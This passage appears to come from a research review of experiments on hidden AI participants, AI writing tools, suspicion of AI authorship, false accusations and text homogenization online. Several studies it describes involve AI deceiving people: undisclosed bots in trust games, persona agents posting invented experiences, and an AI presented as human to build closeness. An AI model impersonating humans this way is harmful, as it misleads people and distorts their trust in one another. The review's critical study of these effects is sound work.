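The first of two experiments had 375 participants. In 15 groups, all the candidates were people. In another 15, half the candidates were GPT-4o bots, and nobody knew that bots might be present. The bots had no instructions about strategy but were much more generous than the people in the same groups, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4. In principle, they were also easy to recognise by the length of their answers, which averaged 120 characters compared with 48 for people. A selector who always invested in the candidate who wrote more would have done well.

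Selectors didn't learn this. When they invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Their choices were suboptimal in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the all-human groups (p = 0.040). With 15 groups in each condition, the 95% interval for that 11-point difference runs from roughly 1 to 21 points, so the result shows at best that some harm occurred, and the size of that harm is very uncertain.

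Selectors' beliefs are more informative. In all-human groups, they expected 12.8 points back and candidates returned 12.3, so they were about right. In mixed groups, they expected 13.7 points from the bots, which returned over 5 points more than that. Their expectations of people started out accurate, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people who returned 9.7. Jiang and colleagues describe this as crediting humans with the bots' kindness. One would also expect this from anyone who can't tell the two kinds of candidate apart and forms a single expectation for both.

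This is one of the clearest demonstrations of epistemic harm from hidden machines, because the researchers could measure exactly what the beliefs were about. Although the hidden bots worsened selectors' judgment, selectors probably earned slightly more points with them. By a rough calculation from the averages, an investment returned about 15 points in the mixed groups and 12 in the all-human ones. The second figure should be somewhat higher, since selectors in all-human groups chose better, but that may not eliminate the difference.

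Jiang and colleagues measured beliefs only within the game, so it is an open question whether the mistaken belief would do damage elsewhere. Someone who leaves the game expecting more generosity from strangers might be easier to cheat, or might just be more pleasant to be around. The people playing as candidates returned about as much in the mixed groups as in the all-human ones, so the bots' generosity didn't noticeably improve their behaviour.

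### What AI does to the quality of a discussion

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* describes an experiment on AI-assisted writing rather than on machine participants. The researchers put 680 Americans into groups of five on a Reddit-like site, where they discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. The control condition had no AI. In the other four, everyone in a group had the same tool: a chatbot in a sidebar, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. People knew about their own tool, but nobody told them whether other people's comments contained AI text.

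The tools made people write more. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chatbot and 18.8 without AI. The conversation starters spread participation more evenly across the group, and were the only tool that clearly made a comment more likely to get a reply. People with the chatbot or the ready-made replies also said they'd be more willing to join online discussions if they had that help.

The same people were less pleased as readers. Every tool increased the number of "dislike" reactions. People rated others' comments as less informative and of lower quality in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups than in the control groups. With every tool except the ready-made replies, they also gave lower ratings to the replies they received. In their written feedback, many called AI text in others' comments generic or robotic.

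It is hard to tell how much of this was a reaction to the text itself. Participants suspected 13.8% of the others of using AI in the control groups, and 38% to 44% in the groups with AI tools. Anyone with an AI button on their own screen could guess that the others had one too, and may have rated the comments lower for that reason. In the chatbot groups, little of the text came directly from the machine, as only 13% to 16% of comments visibly overlapped with what the chatbot had written. Independent raters who didn't know about the tools, like those in the team experiment, could have settled whether the comments were worse.

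The researchers also conclude that AI lowers the quality of later conversation even among people who don't use it. This spillover would be important, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect it. Either everyone in a group had the tool or nobody did, so the non-users in groups with the tool had chosen not to use it and may have differed from users in other ways. A better test would give the tool to two randomly chosen members of each five-person group and examine the other three members' comments.

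The study also had only 136 groups, or about 27 per condition, and people who argue with each other for half an hour don't give independent answers. The analysis seems to treat their answers as independent, so the weaker results may not be reliable.

Other experiments found improvements in quality. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments on simulated social media with AI-written summaries of the discussion. People who saw a summary wrote better comments, with no systematic increase in toxicity, and their wording moved closer to the summary's. But they engaged less with the threads, probably because the summary gave them less reason to read the discussion. The summaries didn't pose as members of the discussion, so their effect on quality didn't depend on impersonation.

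The Thanksgiving experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues comes closer to the case of hidden members, but the students knew AI agents might be among them. Far fewer students went unanswered in the threads with AI, which was almost inevitable because the agents wrote about a third of all comments and replied to around 70% of the students. Being answered mostly didn't draw students into the discussion. The share who posted a second time was 56% without AI and 55% or 58% with it.

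The agents also did not noticeably increase replies between students. Each student replied to other students an average of 0.48 times in threads without AI, 0.50 times in threads with "persona" agents, whose invented characters drew on real Reddit users, and 0.35 times in threads with generic agents. There were so few threads that even the drop to 0.35 may be due to chance. The most encouraging result, a fall in the mean pairwise similarity of students' own posts from 0.40 to about 0.30, may also be due to chance.

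Generic agents asked questions. When a student recalled the year the family dog ate the holiday meal, one agent asked whether enough was left to salvage dinner, and the student came back to finish the story. Persona agents wrote in the first person in 94% of their posts, sharing invented Thanksgiving experiences. Students in threads with generic agents felt somewhat more "heard" than those in threads without AI, at 5.1 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The score with persona agents was also 4.5, so the invented experiences didn't seem to make students feel more heard.

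### Hidden accounts that agree with each other

None of these experiments tests synthetic consensus directly. A direct test would vary how many hidden accounts take the same side, then measure people's opinions and their estimates of what others think. In the teams with two contrarian agents, the agents shared a habit of disagreeing rather than an opinion, and Yan and colleagues didn't ask anyone what they thought the majority believed.

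The teams with two agents are also little help in measuring how harm changes with the number of agents. The confidence interval for their loss of psychological safety overlaps almost completely with the interval for teams with one contrarian agent. The second agent also replaced a person, so any extra drop could come partly from having no human ally in the chat.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated discussion threads with AI summaries. Some summaries gave the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed, and these percentages made people conform more to the majority. An operator who could shift the percentage with fake accounts might therefore shift opinions too. But in an ordinary thread without a percentage, people have to estimate the majority view from the comments they happen to read, and they may think of ten similar comments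 as only a few.

In the shape-naming experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, agents influenced wording more than the human members did once they made up a third of the group. That gives a rough idea of the share needed to sway a discussion, which would be easy to reach in a thread with nine participants but very hard in one with thousands. People may also be far more willing to adopt a stranger's word for an abstract shape than a stranger's view on immigration.

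An experiment on synthetic consensus wouldn't be difficult to run. Each participant would read a prepared thread on their own, with zero, one, two, four or eight hidden accounts on one side. Every version would have to contain the same arguments, spread over more or fewer accounts, so that adding accounts didn't also add reasons. Participants would then state their own view and estimate what share of the public agrees.

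Suppose each added account wins over one reader in a hundred, these effects simply add up, and half the readers hold the view to begin with. Comparing threads with four accounts to threads with none would take about 2,400 people per arm, while measuring the effect of a single account would take about 39,000 per arm. A study of ordinary size could therefore test whether a small cluster of accounts matters, and comparing four accounts with eight would show whether the effect levels off. Because each person reads alone, participants would not influence one another.

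### The machine's behaviour and its concealment

In the team experiment, supportive and contrarian agents were equally hidden, so any difference between them comes from the few paragraphs of instructions that Yan and colleagues gave them. Subtracting the effects in the table gives a gap of 0.82 SD in psychological safety and 1.45 SD in discussion quality. When people rated their trust in each teammate on a seven-point scale, supportive agents scored 5.57, humans 5.47 and contrarian agents 4.87. On these measures, supportive agents did as well as people, and contrarian agents did much worse.

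The experiment never varied concealment, so its results don't show that concealment is harmless. Yan and colleagues checked whether people who were better at spotting the machine reacted differently, and the main effects remained. But everyone guessed at close to chance, so there was hardly any real awareness to compare.

The second experiment by Jiang and colleagues did vary concealment. All 300 participants knew that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones. At first, selectors avoided the labelled bots, while concealment protected the hidden bots from this prejudice. Over the rounds, selectors learned how generous the labelled bots were, and these bots came to win more investments than the people did. Selectors still underestimated the labelled bots, but by less than when the bots were hidden and selectors lacked this chance to learn.

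The harm from concealment in this game depended on how the bots behaved. If they had returned as much as people typically do, selectors would have learned nothing useful from an icon. The more a machine differs from a person in some way that matters, the more people lose by not being able to tell them apart. Jiang and colleagues' bots were kinder than people, so selectors who couldn't identify them missed an opportunity. If bots promised a lot and returned little, the same confusion would cause selectors a direct loss and also make them think worse of honest people.

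## What suspicion of machines does to trust

People can also come to think worse of honest strangers without meeting any machines. Once readers know that AI could have written any post, they have some reason to doubt every post, and a real person has no easy way to reassure them. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this "authorship spillover" in *PEERPEN*. They interviewed 15 people who had tried an AI tool for writing replies on mental health forums. Participants expected that if such tools became common, readers would doubt even replies that people wrote alone. This is a forecast from a small sample, so it needs testing.

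The more machines readers imagine, the more trust real people lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader would give a person's post 7 out of 10 for trust and a machine's post 3, but can't tell them apart. If the reader thinks a fifth of posts come from machines, every post should get 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, and real people lose 0.8 points. If the true share is also a fifth, the reader's trust is right on average, although still too low for each real person. If the true share is 2%, the right score is 6.92, so 0.72 of the 0.8 points lost come from overestimating the share of machines.

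### Airbnb hosts under suspicion

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) tested how suspicion of AI affects trust when no AI is involved. Participants read real Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, and rated their trust in each host from 0 to 100. The researchers varied only what they told participants about AI. In the first experiment, with 389 people, half believed the hosts had written all ten profiles and half believed an AI system had. Average trust was 66.6 in both groups.

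The researchers then told a new group that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly participants suspected that a profile was AI-written, the less they trusted the host. For each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", trust was 2.5 points lower for profiles that had scored well in earlier research and 0.8 points lower for those that had scored badly. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. But they had not randomised which profiles participants suspected, and someone who dislikes a profile for other reasons may be quicker to call it artificial.

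Their third experiment largely avoided this problem. The researchers chose 30 new profiles that a separate group had judged typical of either AI or people. They then randomly assigned 208 participants to four conditions. The table shows average trust, calculated from their regression.

| What participants believed or did | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
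| AI wrote some, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and participants first judged which | 69.4 | 66.2 |

When participants believed that AI had written some profiles, AI-like profiles lost 3 to 5 points relative to human-like ones, or about 0.2 to 0.3 SD. The loss was statistically significant in all three conditions after the researchers adjusted for some people rating higher than others.

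Suspicion seems mainly to have moved trust from some hosts to others, although the result is often read as showing that suspicion lowers trust in general. Without labels, trust in AI-like profiles fell by only 0.9 points and trust in human-like ones rose by 2.2, so hosts as a whole lost no trust. Overall trust fell noticeably only when participants had to judge each profile's origin first, and that drop of about 2.4 points is small enough to be due to chance. The hosts who lost trust had merely written in a style that readers associated with AI, such as a list of facts with few personal details.

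### Later experiments with real AI

Jakesch and colleagues ran their experiments before ChatGPT existed, and no AI wrote any of the profiles. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) used real AI text but didn't mention AI until participants had finished their ratings. They had two models revise each of six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 in four ways. Then 214 people each rated one original and three revised posts.

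AI revision had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent a post seemed. When participants then tried to identify the revised posts, they were right 49% of the time, and they tended to assume a human author when unsure. The instruction that changed ratings most also told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original, and readers found those posts more trustworthy. By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 SD, so it could have missed a smaller penalty. The result still fits the Airbnb study, in which trust depended on what readers believed about the author.

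Economic games test what people do rather than how they rate others. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play five two-player games for money, with ChatGPT making some of the decisions. One game was about trusting a partner with money, much like the one Jiang and colleagues used. Players who knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner were less trusting, less fair and less cooperative.

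*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that players who were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they did with people. This is evidence against the idea that the mere possibility of AI lowers trust. The result may differ from the Airbnb study's because a decision to send or keep money comes with no wording to scrutinise, whereas a profile's wording can look suspicious. Forum posts are more like profiles in this respect. The games were also single encounters between strangers, so they can't show whether suspicion builds up over months on the same forum.

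Telling people that they are talking to an AI can also remove a benefit. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports on 492 people who had online text conversations designed to build friendship. In the emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to AI partners than to human ones, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. Measuring only closeness would make this deception look like a benefit, although people might feel differently on learning that they had befriended an AI.

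### When honesty costs more than silence

If people trust known AI users less, anyone who uses AI has a reason to hide it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than people who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, and a positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*. The university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI was used for grading, and that clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI.

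The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust in people fell even further when a third party exposed them, so staying silent risks a larger loss. Suppose disclosure reduces trust in someone by 16% and exposure would reduce it by 24% (an invented figure). Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 16/24, or two thirds. Readers identify AI text at roughly chance level, so most people who stay silent face a much smaller risk of exposure than that.

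As a result, the most honest AI users lose the most trust. A member who admits that a chatbot tidied up their grammar loses trust immediately, while an undisclosed machine participant loses none unless someone finds it out. If members respond by no longer disclosing, readers can infer less about who wrote an unlabelled post, which gives them more reason to suspect everyone.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, offers an explanation for the penalty. People who disclosed AI use seemed less typical of their profession, less committed to their work and less authentic, and these impressions accounted statistically for the drop in trust. One of the Airbnb participants had reacted similarly, calling hosts who used AI "a bit lazy" and wondering what else they would be lazy about. Inferring laziness from AI use may be reasonable for work that depends on effort,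 such as grading essays. It is less clearly reasonable for a forum comment, where readers may care more about whether the argument is right.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people up to £1 extra for counting emojis in five grids. Some could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. Another 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy this bonus, though they gained nothing by doing so. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI for every grid. AI use doesn't explain all of this, since a few players in such games destroy money for no apparent reason, but the amount destroyed rose with the number of times a person had used AI.

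The experiment also compared what people said about their AI use with records of it. Those who reported using no AI lost more money than those whose records showed no use. But among heavy users, those who reported their use lost less than those whose records revealed it. Players apparently doubted people who denied using AI and were somewhat more lenient toward those who admitted it. No one could stay silent, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting AI use is better than saying nothing.

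Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which political and lifestyle news carried no AI disclosure, a single line or a detailed note. Not every disclosure reduced trust, and about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Joos and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Yang (2024) in which AI labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text. The results may be mixed because the clearest penalties concern a person whose effort is in question, while a label on an article is more about the text.

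### Lost trust and better-calibrated trust

A drop in trust isn't necessarily harmful. If readers have stopped believing machine-made falsehoods, their trust has become better calibrated, meaning it more closely matches what is trustworthy. To distinguish this from a simple loss of trust, researchers have to show people both items known to be genuine and items known to be false, and count the mistakes on each.

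*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a two-minute video on how AI can produce political disinformation, others watched one on AI art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four AI-made fakes, and judged whether the events in each had happened.

People who had seen the video warning about disinformation called items fake about 4 percentage points more often than the control group did. The increase was similar for genuine and false news. Their ability to tell the two apart was 0.14 on the d′ scale, where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.12 in the control group. The warning seems to have made people more sceptical without making them more accurate. The extra scepticism is itself uncertain, because the analysis treated each person's eight answers as independent. When the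 researchers instead compared each person's overall tendency to answer "fake", the groups didn't differ significantly.

General scepticism can still be useful if enough of what people read is false. Suppose a warning makes readers reject an extra 4% of all items, whether false or genuine. If half of 1,000 items are false, readers reject 20 more false items and 20 more genuine ones. If only 1% are false, they reject 0.4 more false items and almost 40 more genuine ones. The same warning might therefore help readers on a forum full of bots and harm them on an ordinary one.

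Most trust studies can't distinguish justified distrust from mistaken distrust. All the Airbnb profiles were genuine, so any loss of trust in them was a mistake, but the experiments couldn't show whether the same suspicion would have helped people spot real AI profiles. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in people who used AI, but not whether those people deserved less of it. Dvorak and colleagues came closer because they knew what ChatGPT did in the games. Petrova reports that its choices were usually cooperative and that players lost money by expecting it to be selfish. ChatGPT was a poor partner only in a game where both players had to pick the same item from a list, because it rarely chose the obvious one.

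In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a press photograph or an almost identical AI image, each with or without a credit or label. When the real photograph had no credit, 47.2% of readers thought it was AI, compared with 45.8% for the unlabelled AI image. Naming the photographer lowered the share for the real photograph only to 42.9%.

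People who believed the picture was AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the publisher's newsletter, even when the picture was real. If the belief caused the whole gap, the publisher would lose almost 5 sign-ups per 100 readers to doubt about genuine photographs. That estimate is probably too high, because people who already dislike a publication may be more likely to think its pictures are fake. The randomised comparison found no significant difference in sign-ups between the four versions. Adena and colleagues call this a precise null, but with about 700 people per version, they could reliably detect only differences of around 7 points.

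### A newspaper's quiz about AI images

People can lose trust in general without turning away from every source. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in which a reminder of how convincing AI images can be lowered readers' trust in news but made them read the newspaper more.

In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The other half saw three pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. Readers got only 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the geography questions, so the AI quiz warned them by letting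 them get answers wrong.

Readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.3 SD more concerned about misinformation and had 0.1 SD less trust in news. In July 2026 slides with the same title, Campante and colleagues break down the fall in trust by source. An index of six news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.1 SD, while trust in each one fell by about 0.05 SD. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 from an average of 2.9. This effect is real but tiny, and it took thousands of participants to detect.

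The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.6%. That is about one extra visit every nine days. The effect then faded and was no longer statistically significant after the first five days.

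Subscriptions showed a longer-lasting difference. Five months later, retention was 1.1% higher in the AI quiz group. That amounts to about a third fewer cancellations, because few subscribers cancel within five months anyway. By a rough calculation, the difference is about 37 cancellations, with an interval from about 8 to 65. Campante and colleagues, one of whom works at the newspaper, estimate that the difference is worth €456,000 a year to it.

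Their explanation is that people value a source by how accurate it is compared with the alternatives. Suppose a newspaper's errors have a variance (the average squared error) of 1 and those of social media posts have a variance of 2. A reader who combines the two sensibly would weight each source by the inverse of its variance, giving the newspaper 67% of the weight. Now suppose AI fakes add 2 to the variance of social media posts but only 0.2 to the newspaper's, because its editors catch most of them. The newspaper's weight rises to 77%, even though both sources now deserve less trust.

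Other explanations are possible. Readers may have been grateful for a useful quiz, or may have seen it as a sign that the newspaper took fakes seriously, which would make the result partly an advertising effect. Frequent readers accounted for the extra visits, and occasional readers showed no change. Most participants already paid for the newspaper, so the experiment can't show whether suspicion sends new readers to trustworthy sources.

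The change in attitudes may not last. A survey of a different sample in February 2026, which Campante and colleagues present as a longer-run result, found no effect on concern or trust. The survey was large enough to rule out a 0.3 SD rise in concern, but too small to rule out a loss of trust as small as the original one. Its respondents rated the Süddeutsche Zeitung 2.997 out of 3 on average, so they were not typical of the public.

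These results are hard to apply to online discussion. People who doubt a picture can turn to a newspaper with editors and a reputation to protect, but members of a forum of strangers have no obvious equivalent. They might move towards people they already know, smaller groups or sites that verify identity. Some would find better conversation there, but newcomers without a reputation would struggle to be heard. Trust in X, Instagram and TikTok fell too, but the researchers had no record of visits to those platforms, so they can't tell whether readers left them for the newspaper. They also didn't test whether readers got better at recognising fakes, so it is unclear whether readers' trust became better calibrated.

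### False accusations

Suspicion also harms people who are wrongly accused. This harm is easier to measure than a general decline in trust because each false accusation happens to a particular person on a particular date, and researchers can count these accusations wherever they know who or what made the content.

In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied a year of posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members try to work out whether images, videos and sound clips are real. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which publishes it later. For 285 of these posts, Elmas compared the answer with the members' collective verdict, which was right 72.3% of the time. Members called 55 of 166 real items AI and missed 24 of 119 AI items.

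The odds that members would call a real item AI grew by about 16% a month, or roughly fivefold over eleven months. Their verdicts on AI items improved at a similar rate, although that trend fell just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, despite the decline mentioned in the paper's introduction. Members had mostly become more likely to answer "AI", whether the item was real or AI.

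This doesn't prove that people in general are growing more suspicious. Posters choose items to fool the others and may have got better at finding real photographs that look artificial. Members also join this forum to look for AI. But they are much better at spotting it than most people, with a d′ of about 1.3, compared with close to 0 for people in chat experiments who guessed whether their teammates were AI.

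Even this level of skill would produce mostly false accusations on an ordinary forum. The number of false accusations for each correct one is

(1 − p)(1 − specificity) / (p × sensitivity)

where p is the share of items that are machine-made. The members' sensitivity was 0.80 and their specificity 0.67. On r/RealOrAI, where 42% of the tested items were AI, this gives about 0.6 false accusations for each correct one. If members judged every post on a forum where 2% were machine-made, there would be about 20.

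Text may be harder to judge than pictures because a personal comment, such as one about someone's divorce, usually has no earlier source to find. Only 3.9% of the r/RealOrAI comments that gave reasons had traced an item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, but such evidence appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of the discussion. This suggests that one good source can settle an argument.

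Some groups may also face more false accusations than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a common complaint among autistic people that others mistake their writing for AI. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector and compared posts from autism forums with similar posts from general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because it flagged short posts more often, the researchers also cut every post to 300 words. The shares were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

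The difference amounts to 40 or 50 extra flags per 10,000 posts. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so a current one might show a larger gap or none. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written. The study also measured a detector's errors, not people's accusations, and people may react to different features of a text.

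The direct evidence on accusations by people is mostly self-reported. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. Some of these teenagers may have used AI and denied it, but that would explain the difference between the groups only if false denials were more common in one of them.

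None of these studies followed the accused to see what happened next. A forum could estimate part of the cost as

posts lost = real members × share falsely accused × average posts lost per accused member

If the forum has 10,000 members, and 3% of them are falsely accused in a year and then write five fewer posts each, it loses 1,500 posts. (These figures are also invented.) The forum can measure the share falsely accused if it verifies identities or keeps reliable records of who wrote what.

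The number of posts lost per accusation is harder to estimate, since people who attract accusations may differ from other members in how much they post. Where moderators act on a detector's score, researchers could compare real members just above the cut-off with those just below it. This comparison would miss people who avoid accusation by changing how they write, such as by dropping the lists and formal phrasing that readers associate with AI. To find them, researchers would have to look for changes in how unaccused members write.

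## Whether views and writing become more alike

Homogenization can affect people's wording, their views or both. For example, someone who stops using lists and formal phrases to avoid being mistaken for a chatbot has changed how they write but not what they think. If AI makes everyone phrase an argument the same way, discussions become duller, and readers lose a clue to whether several people reached a conclusion independently. If AI leads everyone to the same view, the group also loses the independent judgements that let individual errors cancel out. That would be much more harmful, but nearly all the evidence concerns text, which is a poor guide to how varied people's opinions are.

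Computer code is one of the few kinds of writing in which researchers can separate expression from ideas fairly cleanly. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared entries to the same contests on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, from 2019 to mid-2026. The code grew more alike in its literal wording. For example, contestants increasingly started their random number generators with 42, a programmers' joke from Douglas Adams. Burtch found no evidence that their ways of solving the problems also grew more alike. But contestants have a reason to try something different, since copying everyone else's approach rarely wins. People arguing online have no such incentive, so their ideas could still converge.

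### A similarity score for three texts

Most studies of online text use mean pairwise similarity. A language model first converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. Researchers then score each pair of texts, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Finally, they average the scores. Suppose that residents of a town post three demands:

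1. Close Mill Lane to cars.
2. Keep Mill Lane open to cars.
3. Open the library on Sundays.

If, to use invented scores, the two posts about Mill Lane have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.2 with the library post, the mean is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4. The two most similar posts come from people who disagree, because an embedding usually depends more on the topic than on which side the writer takes. If the third resident asks for a speed camera on Mill Lane instead, and this raises both of the lower scores to 0.6, the mean rises to 0.67 although nobody has changed their mind.

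*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) tracked comments on two political Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, around 30 American political events. Comments in separate threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. When the researchers removed each week's main topic from the embeddings, the remaining similarity did not rise. Researchers who compare the years before and after ChatGPT could therefore mistake the effect of a few eventful months for homogenization.

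### Petitions on Change.org

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October, but Australians got it only in late December, for internal logistical reasons. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used eleven weeks of this gap for a difference-in-differences study, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and based their main estimates on about 279,000 in English from the four countries.

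Access to Change.org's AI writing tool raised the mean pairwise similarity of petitions by 23% (0.056, from 0.240 beforehand) and their median length by 49% (54 words, from 110). Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions in the countries with the tool, but Change.org did not tell readers about AI at the time, either on the petitions or on its home page.

Fourteen graduate students rated a sample of petitions from before and after the launch, and scored the later ones about 0.7 points higher for both writing quality and persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. But the later petitions did no better at attracting support. The share with at least ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points, and the share with a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 points, though both falls could be due to chance. The fall in signatures is significant when the researchers group their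 errors by month (p = 0.001) but not when they group them by country (p = 0.074). The text may have lacked substance, readers may have recognised the style, or people who put little work into a petition may not have bothered to share it, which is how most petitions get signatures. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rise in similarity probably reflects changes in wording more than changes in what petitioners demanded. The mix of topics hardly changed, while the share of petition titles containing the verb "implement" rose from under 1% to 4% or 5%. The rise also doesn't show that people who didn't use the tool began to write like it. If half the petitions came from the tool, a quarter of all pairs would consist of two AI drafts. An average similarity of 0.464 within those pairs would account for the whole increase, even if no other pair became more alike.

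The 95% confidence interval for the increase, from 0.049 to 0.063, is narrow, but it reflects variation from month to month and makes little allowance for having only one country without the tool. If something else had made Australian petitions more varied that spring, the difference would have appeared as an effect of AI. Corpus and colleagues checked their results for length and signatures against New Zealand and India as well, but apparently not their result for similarity.

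### A break that came from comment length

Liu (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that conservatives on Reddit, but not progressives, had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The reanalysis, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, replaced Liu's original paper three months after it appeared in August 2026. Liu used 6.06 million comments from r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, posted between 2019 and 2025 by users who label their own politics. With the original measure, similarity among right-leaning users of r/AskConservatives rose 0.96 SD above its earlier trend after November 2022, where an SD is the usual month-to-month spread before ChatGPT. When Liu held comment length fixed, the rise was 0.13 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48.

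Liu showed that comment length affects measured similarity by cutting 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 each. The commenters and topics stayed the same, but mean similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904. That drop is eight times as large as the rise that the first version attributed to ChatGPT.

This is because the embedding model produced numbers for each word, and Liu averaged them over the whole comment. Averages of many things vary less than averages of a few. The average of two dice rolls can be 2 or 6, while the average of a hundred is nearly always close to 3.5. Similarly, averaging over more words cancels out more of what is peculiar to a comment and leaves mostly what all comments share.

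A small calculation shows how this inflates the score. Suppose each embedding combines a part that all texts share with a part specific to the text, and the specific parts of three posts have a mean similarity of 0.4, as in the first Mill Lane example. If the shared part is c times as large as the specific part, the overall similarity is

(c² + 0.4) / (c² + 1)

This gives a similarity of 0.88 when c is 2 and 0.94 when c is 3. Longer comments have a larger c, so their similarity rises even if their content is as varied as before. With Liu's original model, two random comments already scored about 0.92, leaving little room for differences in meaning to show.

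Right-leaning users' comments on r/AskConservatives shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. As a result, measured similarity fell for several years and then levelled off. The original analysis extended the falling trend past ChatGPT's release and counted the gap between that line and the actual data as homogenization. Liu and Shu confirmed the effect of comment length by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed all information about the original's author, date and topic. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and progressives.

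The corrected measure sorts comments into five bands by length, compares them only within each band and averages the results. Liu also switched to an embedding model designed for comparing sentences, but the length bands alone make the rise statistically insignificant (0.24 SD with the original model).

The test had 80% power to detect a rise of 0.49 SD, so the null result is evidence against an effect as large as the one first reported. It is much weaker evidence on whether conservatives and progressives differed, because that comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.5 SD or more. If the analysis begins in 2021 instead of 2019, however, similarity on r/AskConservatives rises by 0.61 SD among right-leaning users and 0.85 SD among left-leaning ones. Something may have made that forum more uniform, but it affected both sides, and newcomers wrote 73% of the comments there after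 ChatGPT's release.

A better test of whether AI changed people's writing follows the same people over time. Liu measured how similar each author's comments were each month to those of the rest of their group. After ChatGPT's release, authors became very slightly less typical of their group in three of the four groups, by 0.06 to 0.09 SD, and did not change detectably in the fourth. The only clear convergence in the data came earlier, between left-leaning and right-leaning comments within each forum, which grew much closer from 2019 to 2022 and then stopped converging.

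A large effect would have been surprising anyway. The detector that La Cava and colleagues ran on Reddit flagged at most 1.28% of the longer comments in any discussion forum in any month. At that share, only about one in 6,000 pairs of comments would be two AI texts. Even if the true share were several times higher, overall similarity could hardly change unless people also changed their own writing.

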